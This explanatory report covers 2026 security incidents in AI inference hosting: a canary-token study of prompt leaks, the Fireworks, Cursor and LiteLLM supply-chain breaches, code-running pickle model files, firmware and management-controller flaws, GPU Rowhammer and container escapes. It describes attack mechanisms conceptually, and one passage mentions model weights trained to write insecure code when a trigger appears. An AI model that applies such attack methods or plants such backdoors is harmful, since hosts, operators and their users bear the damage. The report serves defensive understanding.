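Some of the leaks needed no break-in. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Dragos* that one inference marketplace sends requests to the cheapest seller. Some sellers listed models at very low prices, switched on ordinary request logging and read what arrived. *Dragos* reports that people on what looked like home internet connections opened the secret links in a browser and tried the passwords. One of them, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a server as its administrator. *Dragos* also reports that some of the marketplace's cheap capacity runs on stolen keys.

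An operator could end up using this marketplace without choosing to. Dragos found a router that was quietly forwarding part of its customers' traffic there. The company running the router told Dragos it had stopped.

Someone who tries a password from a stranger's prompt has plainly read the prompt and means to misuse the password. A visit to a link in the prompt is weaker evidence. Many companies run scanners that automatically open links to look for malware or phishing, and a model with web search may open a page because its address is in the prompt. Either would set off the canary without anyone reading the prompt.

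One example of the study's most disputed kind of finding involves a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name. Between July and October, a system at the lab opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). The same system opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models.

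An automatic scanner could account for most of those visits, and a scanner that keeps nothing does not break a ZDR promise. Even then, text sent to an American host would have reached a system at the lab.

One incident is harder to attribute to a scanner. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging app. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos's report to the provider gave only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted the whole link must have had a stored copy of the prompt. The staff may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, which would be a legitimate reason to look at that copy.

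Non-Chinese companies also store data for long periods. Cornelißen reports that a large American provider opened a secret link more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service.

### What canary tokens miss

A canary token detects the use of a secret, and an attacker can copy a prompt without using anything in it. Suppose that an attacker copies a share *p* of all requests and acts on a share *q* of the secrets in them. If each request is independent of the others, the chance that *n* canaries produce at least one alarm is

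1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If an attacker copies one request in a thousand and tries half of the secrets, 200 canaries would raise an alarm only about 10% of the time, while 10,000 would do so more than 99% of the time. This is a good reason to send very large numbers of prompts. But no number of canaries will detect an attacker who never tries the secrets (*q* = 0). A spy who wants source code or medical records, or a host that quietly keeps prompts to train its next model, may never try a password or open a link.

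Careful thieves can also avoid decoys. An AWS key's identifier encodes its account number, so an attacker who knows which accounts hold canaries can discard those keys without testing them. Or they can wait before acting. Some links in the Dragos study took weeks to trigger an alarm, so a provider that triggers none during a test may still do so later.

The count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum. It doesn't give the share of the industry that attackers have broken into.

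### How the providers and OpenRouter responded

Dragos has not named the breached providers, but three companies have published notices about incidents of their own. Cornelißen summarises them.

Together AI traced its leak to an AI coding agent that published an access token for a private data store while working on public code. Someone used the token to download samples of customers' prompts and searched them for credentials. The prompts were for three open models, and most dated from four days in June and July. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

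An attacker took over an inference server that Phala had deployed without its full security protections. From 21 October to 8 November, the attacker could read requests to one DeepSeek model while the server processed them.

Novita reported a routing error rather than an intrusion. It had mistakenly sent some requests for models made by the Chinese company MiniMax to MiniMax's own API, and third parties may have read or stored them. Novita gave no dates. Such forwarding would explain how a lab's scanner could see prompts that customers had sent to a different host, but it is unclear from the notice whether that happened in the case Dragos described.

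Together's dates include mid-July and Phala's include late October, and Dragos saw thefts at both times. The overlap suggests that these were the same breaches but doesn't prove it, because Dragos gave no names.

The aggregator OpenRouter responded on 22 November, three days after the study came out. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers from its platform and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the individual models that providers offer through it. Some belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It stressed that the tests had found no breach of its own systems. Neither company has disclosed whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

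OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously and is checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. It will also require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. These changes are sensible, and an aggregator is well placed to make them because it sends traffic to so many providers. They also show that the ZDR label was previously based on much weaker checks. Customers still have to trust the aggregator to publish what it finds, and some affected providers have not made a public statement.

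### What zero data retention can prevent

A host that honours zero data retention (ZDR) has no old prompts for a thief to take. This protects against some of the leaks of 2026, but not all of them.

| Case | How the prompts leaked | Would ZDR have helped, if the host honoured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Someone downloaded stored samples | Yes |
| Largest breach in the Dragos study | An attacker apparently copied requests on arrival | No |
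| Phala | An attacker read requests during processing | No |
| Novita | The host forwarded requests to another company | Only if that company also honoured it |
| Marketplace sellers | The sellers read their own logs | Yes, but the sellers chose to keep logs |

The interception cases call for a different defence, trusted hardware, which is meant to hide the prompt from whoever controls the server. Forwarding is as much a contractual problem as a technical one, because the customer sets the flag with the first company on the route, and Dragos warns that it binds only that company.

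Dragos therefore advises customers to choose their own inference providers instead of accepting an aggregator's default pool, and to check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go. It also suggests avoiding reseller marketplaces and buying directly from the model's developer. Fewer companies then see the prompt, but the customer has to trust the developer more, and the system that opened so many links belonged to a developer.

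McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, calls zero data retention (ZDR) a promise rather than a control, and argues that companies should remove secrets on the programmer's laptop before any model sees them. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, but the argument holds up well for credentials. It is much weaker for the rest of a prompt. A hospital can strip out passwords automatically, but its chatbot can't answer a patient's question without the medical details.

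### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. The breaches affected companies whose own systems had no faults.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Greig reported that the investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group had taken billing information and secrets (the keys and tokens that let one program log in to another) belonging to a limited number of customers.

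One of these customers was Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker entered it with Fireworks's valid credentials and read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Alerts designed to detect outsiders are unlikely to flag a supplier's normal login. Fireworks told Uber about the stolen credentials on 9 October. By mid-November, Uber's filings in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island listed a total of 7,870 people, according to a calculation in *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026). Uber also notified people in California and Illinois but did not say how many. It remains unclear why Fireworks, which runs AI models, needed drivers' licence data.

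The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that access to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. Stan reports that across the two incidents, the attackers took datasets and unfinished model weights from some customers. Those customers had chosen Fireworks and could have examined its security, but they probably had no contract with the cloud company.

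Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify customers' chats for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Security incident involving a third-party AI vendor* (2026) shows how slowly the facts emerged. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. Two days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. On 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

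Notion acted quickly, but it could not delete the thieves' copy. Most of the transcripts had no label linking them to a person or workspace. Notion still advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat, because a thief can use a working key without knowing who wrote the message.

### How old coding sessions led to a tampered extension

The attack on Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, went furthest. Cursor used Fireworks for both training and inference, and had given it a key to a storage bucket of traces, which are step-by-step records of what a coding agent read, wrote and ran. The traces came mostly from 2025, from sessions whose settings let Cursor train on them.

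An intruder got the key from Fireworks and copied the traces. The key was read-only, so the intruder could not alter anything in the bucket, but the traces contained some credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. A coding agent often needs a password to deploy a program or query a database, and the password becomes part of the trace. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the stolen data and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials in it, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026).

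Lazzaroni (2026) reported in *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* that the attacker used the credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems, including its source code repositories. In the data from those systems, the attacker found another credential, which gave access to Cursor's marketplace for extensions, the add-ons that programmers install in the editor. The marketplace delivers downloads from a cache of ready-made copies, and on 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into that cache.

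The altered extension tried to install a backdoor that would give the attacker remote login access to the programmer's computer. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the extension was available for about eleven hours and that up to 5,000 users may have received it. The public registry that supplies the cache never held the malicious version, so anyone who checked there would have found a clean extension. The victims also had no way to know that the breach had started at an inference provider, since they had only installed a familiar tool from their editor's own marketplace.

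David recommends that companies limit what each supplier's key can open and which networks it works from, send suppliers as little data as possible, and practise cutting a supplier off quickly. A network limit might have stopped an outsider from using the Uber or Cursor keys, though not one working from inside Fireworks's machines. Expiry dates would also have helped, because most of Cursor's traces were from the previous year and some of the passwords in them had probably been valid for many months. If those passwords had expired after an hour, as temporary cloud credentials can, the thief could not have logged in with them.

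## How compromised software and model files enter a hosted service

The attacker in the Cursor case altered a finished extension on its way to users. An attacker can reach more companies by altering a component that many of them build into their services.

Much of the software around a hosted model consists of free packages that other people wrote. Hosts and operators install them from public registries such as PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and each package may install others. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code inside companies they have never dealt with.

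LiteLLM, one of these packages, is a gateway that does much the same job as an aggregator, but companies run it themselves on their own servers. Their applications send every request to LiteLLM, which passes it on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a local model, keeps logs and tracks budgets. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* put its downloads at more than 95 million a month. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

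### The March attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM publishes new versions through a *pipeline*, an automated system that tests the code, builds the package and uploads it. In early 2026 the pipeline included Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws, and attackers had compromised it. LiteLLM later explained that all the steps in its pipeline shared one environment, which greatly increased the harm a compromised scanner could do. According to Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, the attackers probably used Trivy to steal LiteLLM's PyPI credentials, then used those credentials to publish directly to PyPI.

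The attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI on 24 March. LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while Willison said they were available for a few hours. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the two releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

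LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, signed images, and "Trusted Publishing", which lets PyPI recognise the pipeline so that the company no longer needs a long-lived publishing password. These changes were sensible responses to the March attack, but in October the attacker published through the new pipeline.

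### From a leaked key to a signed release

The October attack began with a common mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents was added to one of LiteLLM's public code repositories. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

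The platform needed a GitHub access token because it let agents propose changes to code on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its repositories. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account that owned the organisation, with all of that account's powers. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token. Two-factor login didn't stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check.

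The attacker then added code to internal repositories that made the build system send out its secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. The release repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

A release normally also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier the same week so that it could release fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway. Relaxing the rule probably made the attack harder to notice, but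 the attack didn't depend on it.

At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, the pipeline published LiteLLM 1.107.0.

### How the malicious version spread and what it could reach

Few of the people who received version 1.107.0 would have chosen to install it. Many companies' build systems fetch the newest version of each package whenever they rebuild a service. Others download LiteLLM as a Docker image, a ready-made container. Users usually request an image by a tag, and the publisher can point some tags to a new version. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images. A host that chose "main-stable" out of caution could have received the malware the next time it restarted a server.

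LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC. The PyPI version was unavailable by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably much smaller, since one company's build servers can download the same package many times a day. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

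The security company SafeDep analysed the release and found three added files, two of which Python loads automatically every time it starts (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). The malicious code therefore ran alongside any Python program on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. One part collected SSH keys (used for remote login), cloud credentials, browser passwords, build-system secrets, and the model-provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The other part was a backdoor. Every hour it looked up the address of a server, ran the collector again, and then downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied.

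The attacker did not have to break into these machines one by one. Code in a package normally runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so any package in a program that can read a customer database can read it too. Cornelißen notes that on cloud servers the malware also requested the server's own credentials from the cloud's metadata service. Legitimate software on a rented server gets access to storage and databases the same way, so the request may not look suspicious.

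About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models those credentials gave access to. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the compromised version on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key the computer could access. Deleting the package would not have been enough, because the attacker already had the secrets.

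### Why attackers target gateways

In August 2026, two months before the second malicious release, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a company's LiteLLM gateway that did not involve a malicious package. The gateway was reachable from the internet, and Microsoft thinks the intruders probably combined two known flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and another that could let an attacker bypass the login.

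Once inside, the intruders read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These can include the keys for every model provider the company uses, the gateway's master key and the password to its database. They used the database password to copy the model settings and the *virtual keys*, which a gateway issues to the company's own teams so that they never handle the providers' keys. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and added an SSH key that would let them return.

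A gateway is an especially attractive target for LLMjacking because it holds all the provider keys, whereas an ordinary application might hold only one. An intruder who controls the gateway could also read or rewrite every prompt and answer, although Microsoft did not report that this happened.

Microsoft investigated a similar intrusion involving RAGFlow, a program that lets a model search a company's documents. The intruders altered RAGFlow so that it sent them each new provider key as an administrator entered it. If the company had replaced its stolen keys without undoing this change, the intruders could have received the new ones too.

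*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no login at all. Wiz also found a way to take full control of the underlying machine through a LiteLLM feature that runs customers' own safety filters.

Microsoft advises companies to protect a gateway as they would their most sensitive store of secrets. They should keep its management pages off the internet, give each team a virtual key with a spending limit, and move provider keys from environment variables into a managed secret store. These steps would make theft harder, but the gateway must fetch the keys to work, so malicious code running inside it may be able to fetch them too. Spending limits at the model provider also help because they still apply after a thief has the real key.

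### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The October attack resembles the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a program on the server that built Orion, SolarWinds' network-management software. The program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a copy with a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. Developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished update. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. Nine months passed between the first malicious updates and their discovery.

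Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, by joining the project rather than stealing an account. Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who ran the project to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and released a version with the backdoor in February 2024. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote-login program.

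Jia Tan disguised the hostile code as test data in the public repository. The script that activated it was only in the release files. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the release, while investigating why logins took half a second longer than they should. Most Linux distributions had not yet moved that version out of testing.

Better protection of accounts and build servers could have stopped the attacks on SolarWinds and LiteLLM, but it would have done little to stop Jia Tan, who was authorized to publish releases. An AI host that installs free packages has to trust many such maintainers, most of whom it knows only by username.

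### Model files that run code

A host also downloads model files, and some of these can run code too, because the file may contain more than the weights.

PyTorch, a software library that most AI developers use, has traditionally saved models with *pickle*, Python's general method for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one type of instruction calls a function that the file names. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The attack then works as follows:

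1. The attacker adds the instruction to a working model and uploads the file to a public model library.
2. A host downloads the file and tells PyTorch to load it.
3. While rebuilding the model, Python reaches the instruction and runs the attacker's command.
4. Python finishes loading the weights, and the model answers prompts normally.

The command runs before anyone sends the model a prompt, so testing the model's answers may not detect it. It also runs with the serving program's permissions, which on a model server typically include access to weights and customers' prompts.

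Safetensors, a format developed by the model library Hugging Face, removes this danger because its files contain no instructions to execute. A file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory.

PyTorch has also made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default blocked calls to functions outside an approved list. This protects less than a file format that contains no instructions, because it depends on the filter having no flaws. Researchers found that in earlier versions, a specially made file could run code even with the restriction on.

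A host that accepts only safetensors files still has to check the rest of the download. Some models come with their own Python code, which the host's software will run if someone has turned on a setting to trust it. The program that loads the model can also have ordinary bugs.

Safer formats also don't prevent harmful behaviour that comes from the weights. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code when its input contains a trigger, safetensors stores its weights as it would any other model's.

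### Pinned versions and bills of materials

A company can *pin* a package by specifying the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. Pinning worked well against both LiteLLM attacks. In March, it protected users of the official Docker image, which was built with pinned packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October, anyone who had pinned an earlier version kept it. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) relayed advice to pin version 1.106.2 by its digest, a hash of the contents. A digest is safer than a tag, which can later point to different contents.

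But a company that pins a package to avoid malicious releases, and then never updates it, remains exposed to attackers who have read about the old version's flaws. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks API keys, and versions before 1.84.0 could contain the login bypass that Microsoft linked to the August case.

Some companies wait a few days before they install anything new. A week's delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. A week would not have been enough for XZ Utils or SolarWinds, and waiting only works if other people install and examine the new version first. Delay is also risky when the new version fixes a security flaw, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most serious flaws through a private registry before it publishes them.

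A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists every component in a program, with versions. It is most useful after a warning. On 21 October, a company with accurate SBOMs could have found its copies of version 1.107.0 in minutes, including those inside other packages. An SBOM can also show that a program is not affected. When attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM could tell its users that it did not include that package.

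An SBOM doesn't show that a component is safe. Before the warning, an entry for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have looked like any other. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, the training datasets and any fine-tuning. These entries are harder to check than software versions, because nobody can recover a complete list of the training data from the weights. If a publisher omits a dataset, or doesn't know that someone poisoned it, the list will be wrong and may still look complete.

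### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature links a file to whoever controls a secret signing key and shows that the file has not changed since it was signed. This helps detect tampering during delivery. For instance, the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace differed from the publisher's copy, so it would have failed a check against the original's signature.

A valid signature doesn't show that a release is safe. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM and then installed the malware.

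In November LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key. Its pipeline now uses "keyless" signing, which generally means it obtains a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. But the October attacker made the pipeline sign the release, and someone who took over the new pipeline could presumably do the same.

Signatures on models have similar limits. A publisher can hash every file in a model and sign the list of hashes. A host can then confirm that its copy matches the original, but not that the original was free of poisoning. API customers can't make this check because they never receive the files.

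### Build provenance and reproducible builds

*Build provenance* is a signed record of which system built a release, from which source code and with which settings. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known standard for it. Its first level requires only that a provenance record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps. After the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) said it was adding SLSA provenance so that users could verify where a release came from.

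Provenance might have exposed the October attack, in which the attacker redirected the release system to a different repository. Users could have noticed the change by comparing the recorded repository with the expected one, but not if the record named only LiteLLM's official release system. Provenance would also have been unreliable in the SolarWinds case, where the intruders controlled the build server, although the isolation that SLSA's third level requires is meant to make this harder. It would not have been enough to stop the XZ Utils backdoor either, because Jia Tan could have put the missing script in the public repository and let an uncompromised build service produce the backdoored release with accurate provenance.

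With a *reproducible build*, users don't have to trust the build server. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and file order, so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Independent people can then build the program themselves and compare hashes, which will differ if the server has added something.

Singh did a partial version of this by hand when he compared the source files in the 1.107.0 release with LiteLLM's public repository. The release did not match the repository's code for that version. It was closest to a later version, but with five files edited. One of these had an extra line that made the build tool include a folder named "cook", which contained the malware and appeared nowhere in the public code. The mismatch in March had been easier to spot because, as Willison (2026) noticed, the malicious versions had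 no corresponding release on GitHub.

The other four edits Singh found were harmless and also appeared in legitimate LiteLLM releases. An automatic comparison would therefore have flagged good releases too, and users would probably have learned to ignore the warnings. Reproducible builds are useful only if developers first remove such differences, which takes a lot of work for AI software that combines many packages and specialised code for graphics chips. Reproducible builds also can't detect a backdoor that is already in the source code.

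Outsiders can rarely rebuild a model's weights. Developers seldom publish all their training data, and a large training run can cost many millions of dollars. Even with the same data, small differences in the order of calculations usually produce different weights. A host can confirm that its copy of a model matches the publisher's, but it generally can't repeat the training to check whether someone tampered with the original.

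## How hardware, firmware and shared machines can be compromised

A host can check every package and model file it installs and still run them on a machine that someone has tampered with. Firmware and chips start before any security software, so they can change the information that software receives. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, an article for the trade publication TechTarget, Osborne (2026) points to memory errors in GPUs, ways around the protections in server firmware, and counterfeit chips. Researchers have demonstrated the memory and firmware attacks on real machines, and the trade in counterfeit equipment is well documented. The evidence is much weaker for the most famous allegation, that spies added secret chips to servers in the factory.

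### What sits beneath the operating system

A typical AI server contains a second, smaller computer called the *baseboard management controller* (BMC). It has its own processor, memory and storage, and it starts as soon as the server has mains power. Staff use it to remotely switch the server on or off, see its screen and install an operating system.

When a server starts, its boot firmware, usually UEFI, prepares the processor and memory and then loads the operating system or hypervisor. Network cards and GPUs run their own firmware and can read and write the server's main memory directly, unless a circuit called an IOMMU restricts them.

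| Part | Who could alter it in design or at the factory | Who could alter it in shipping, use or repair | Would reinstalling the software remove the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor or GPU | The designer, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, the chip factory | Someone who swaps in another chip | No; the owner has to replace the chip |
| Boot firmware | The firmware company, the board maker | A courier or technician with access to the board, or an intruder with administrator rights | No; the owner has to rewrite the board's flash memory |
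| Network card | The card maker and its firmware suppliers | Someone who swaps the card or rewrites its firmware | No; the owner has to rewrite the firmware or replace the card |
| Management controller | The controller's chip maker, the firmware company, the board maker | A technician, an earlier customer, or an intruder on the management network | No; even a firmware update may fail to remove it |

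Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove a compromise in firmware or hardware because it only writes to the server's disks. Firmware is stored in separate memory chips, and a change to a chip's circuits is permanent.

At least one government has tampered with equipment in transit. An internal document from the US National Security Agency, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants and sending it on.

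### Flaws in management controllers

In March 2025 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let an attacker on the network skip the login. The Hacker News (2025) listed affected machines from Asus, ASRock Rack and HPE, including the HPE Cray XD670, a server built for AI work. AMI released a fix that month, and HPE and Lenovo added it to their own updates, but owners have to take a server offline to install it.

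On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline to apply the fix or stop using the product. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

HD Moore, who led the canary-token study, also examined firmware from 40 vendors. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) reports 123 confirmed flaws, 23 of them critical or high-risk, across 31 vendors. Most require a login, but Moore found four ways to become an administrator without one. *Lights Out BMC Research*, a notice from his company, runZero, lists affected controllers from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI, as well as OpenBMC, a free controller system that large cloud companies also use.

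Moore scanned 125,430 management devices on the public internet. An attacker could take over about 2% of them without a password using previously known flaws, and 23% once the new flaws were included. In a sample of 130,448 devices inside corporate networks, the share rose from 8% to 29%. Neither sample was specific to AI hosts, which may isolate their controllers better than the average company. runZero advises owners to install fixes as vendors release them and to keep controllers off the internet in the meantime.

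An implant in a controller can be very hard to remove. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found one, iLOBleed, in HPE servers. It could wipe a server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, iLOBleed faked the update and stayed in place. The administrator had no easy way to notice, because the controller itself reports which version it is running.

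This matters for companies that rent out whole servers, because the customer controls the operating system and on many models can use it to reconfigure the controller without a password. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer could leave an implant in the controller firmware for the next customer, a weakness it named Cloudborne. Eclypsium made a harmless change to the firmware of a server in IBM's cloud, returned the server, and found the change still there when it rented the machine again. IBM responded by rewriting controller firmware between customers. Moore notes that such companies now disable the channel between the operating system and the controller.

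Moore also recommends a separate management network and a unique username and password for every controller. Only the host can take these steps. A developer on a rented virtual machine normally can't see the controller.

### A flaw in shared boot firmware

Most server makers build their boot firmware from the same open-source code, EDK II, so one mistake can affect much of the industry. One such mistake became public in October 2026. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, explains that an attacker could run code before Secure Boot, the feature that blocks unsigned software, takes effect. This code would run only once, but it could install something that runs at every start.

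The flaw is in the part of EDK II that boots a server over the network. An attacker has to reach the server during a network boot, and has to know its exact firmware build to do more than crash it. Hosting providers often use network booting to wipe and reinstall servers, so a server can be exposed during that process.

AI models at Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently in May and September, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). The finders had planned to announce it in January 2027, but AMI published a fix early, which also showed attackers where to look. By 2 December, nobody had reported a real attack, and most servers still lacked the new firmware.

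Some devices will probably never get the update. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, tracks about 10,000 recent device models and considers a quarter of them end-of-life because their makers have released no new firmware in the last two years. Other flaws can also be used to bypass Secure Boot. CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists Cisco and Gigabyte products affected by one in the UEFI Shell, a tool for running commands before the operating system loads.

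### Network cards and counterfeit parts

An attacker who can supply a component may be able to attack a server without breaking in remotely. Moore explains that the management controller queries the network cards, power supplies and GPU boards inside a server for information about each part, and accepts the replies without checking who made the part. Some controllers also mishandle malformed replies. A counterfeit or second-hand network card could therefore attack the controller from inside the machine.

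Most counterfeiters want money rather than access to their buyers' systems. In 2024 a US court sentenced a Florida man to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, some of which had reached the US military. Counterfeits are dangerous even when nobody intended espionage. Eclypsium warns that they may contain modified firmware, passwords written into the code, or old firmware that never receives security fixes.

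### Memory errors in shared GPUs

GPU memory stores bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there before the memory next refreshes it. In a *Rowhammer* attack, an attacker uses this effect to change data they don't have permission to write to.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to do this on a GPU (*GPUHammer*, 2025). They flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. In their test, flipping one bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

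A single bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format stores a normal number as

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

where *E* is a five-bit exponent and *m* holds the remaining digits. The highest bit of *E* is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and this huge value swamps the calculations that follow. Such a crude fault would be easy to notice in a chatbot. Making a model misbehave in a chosen, subtle way would be harder, because the attacker would have to flip particular bits.

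*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more serious attack, which targets the GPU's page tables. These tables record what memory each program may use. By flipping bits in them, an attacker could read and write all of the GPU's memory, secretly alter programs, and then take control of the main processor even with the IOMMU switched on.

Owners could stop both attacks by turning on error-correcting code (ECC), according to OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. ECC stores extra bits so the memory can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. *GPUThor* (2026) later defeated ECC by flipping several bits at once. On four workstation cards, the attack gave an ordinary program full administrator rights with ECC on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Nvidia issued guidance on 21 August 2026, but there was no patch.

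However, the attack causes errors that a host should notice if it investigates them. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that with ECC on, the attack forced an A6000 to reset about every two hours, and within a day the card flagged itself for replacement. Root's *GPUThor* (2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack only partially effective and this type of attack largely theoretical.

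The attack also requires particular hardware. The demonstrations used cards with GDDR6 memory, while the largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs with HBM. Lin and colleagues saw no flipped bits on the A100, which uses HBM. To alter another customer's data, the attacker must also share a GPU with that customer. The risk is therefore greatest for small models on cheap, shared cards, and an operator can avoid much of it by renting a whole GPU.

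### Escapes from containers

Many AI hosts separate customers with containers, which is cheaper than giving each customer a virtual machine. But containers on the same server share one operating system, so a flaw in the software that manages them can let a customer break out of their container.

The Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU, had such a flaw. The security company Wiz showed in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could gain full control of the server. On a shared server, the attacker could have read or altered other customers' data and models. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and Nvidia fixed it in 1.17.8, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025). MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record, listed no known exploitation in July 2025.

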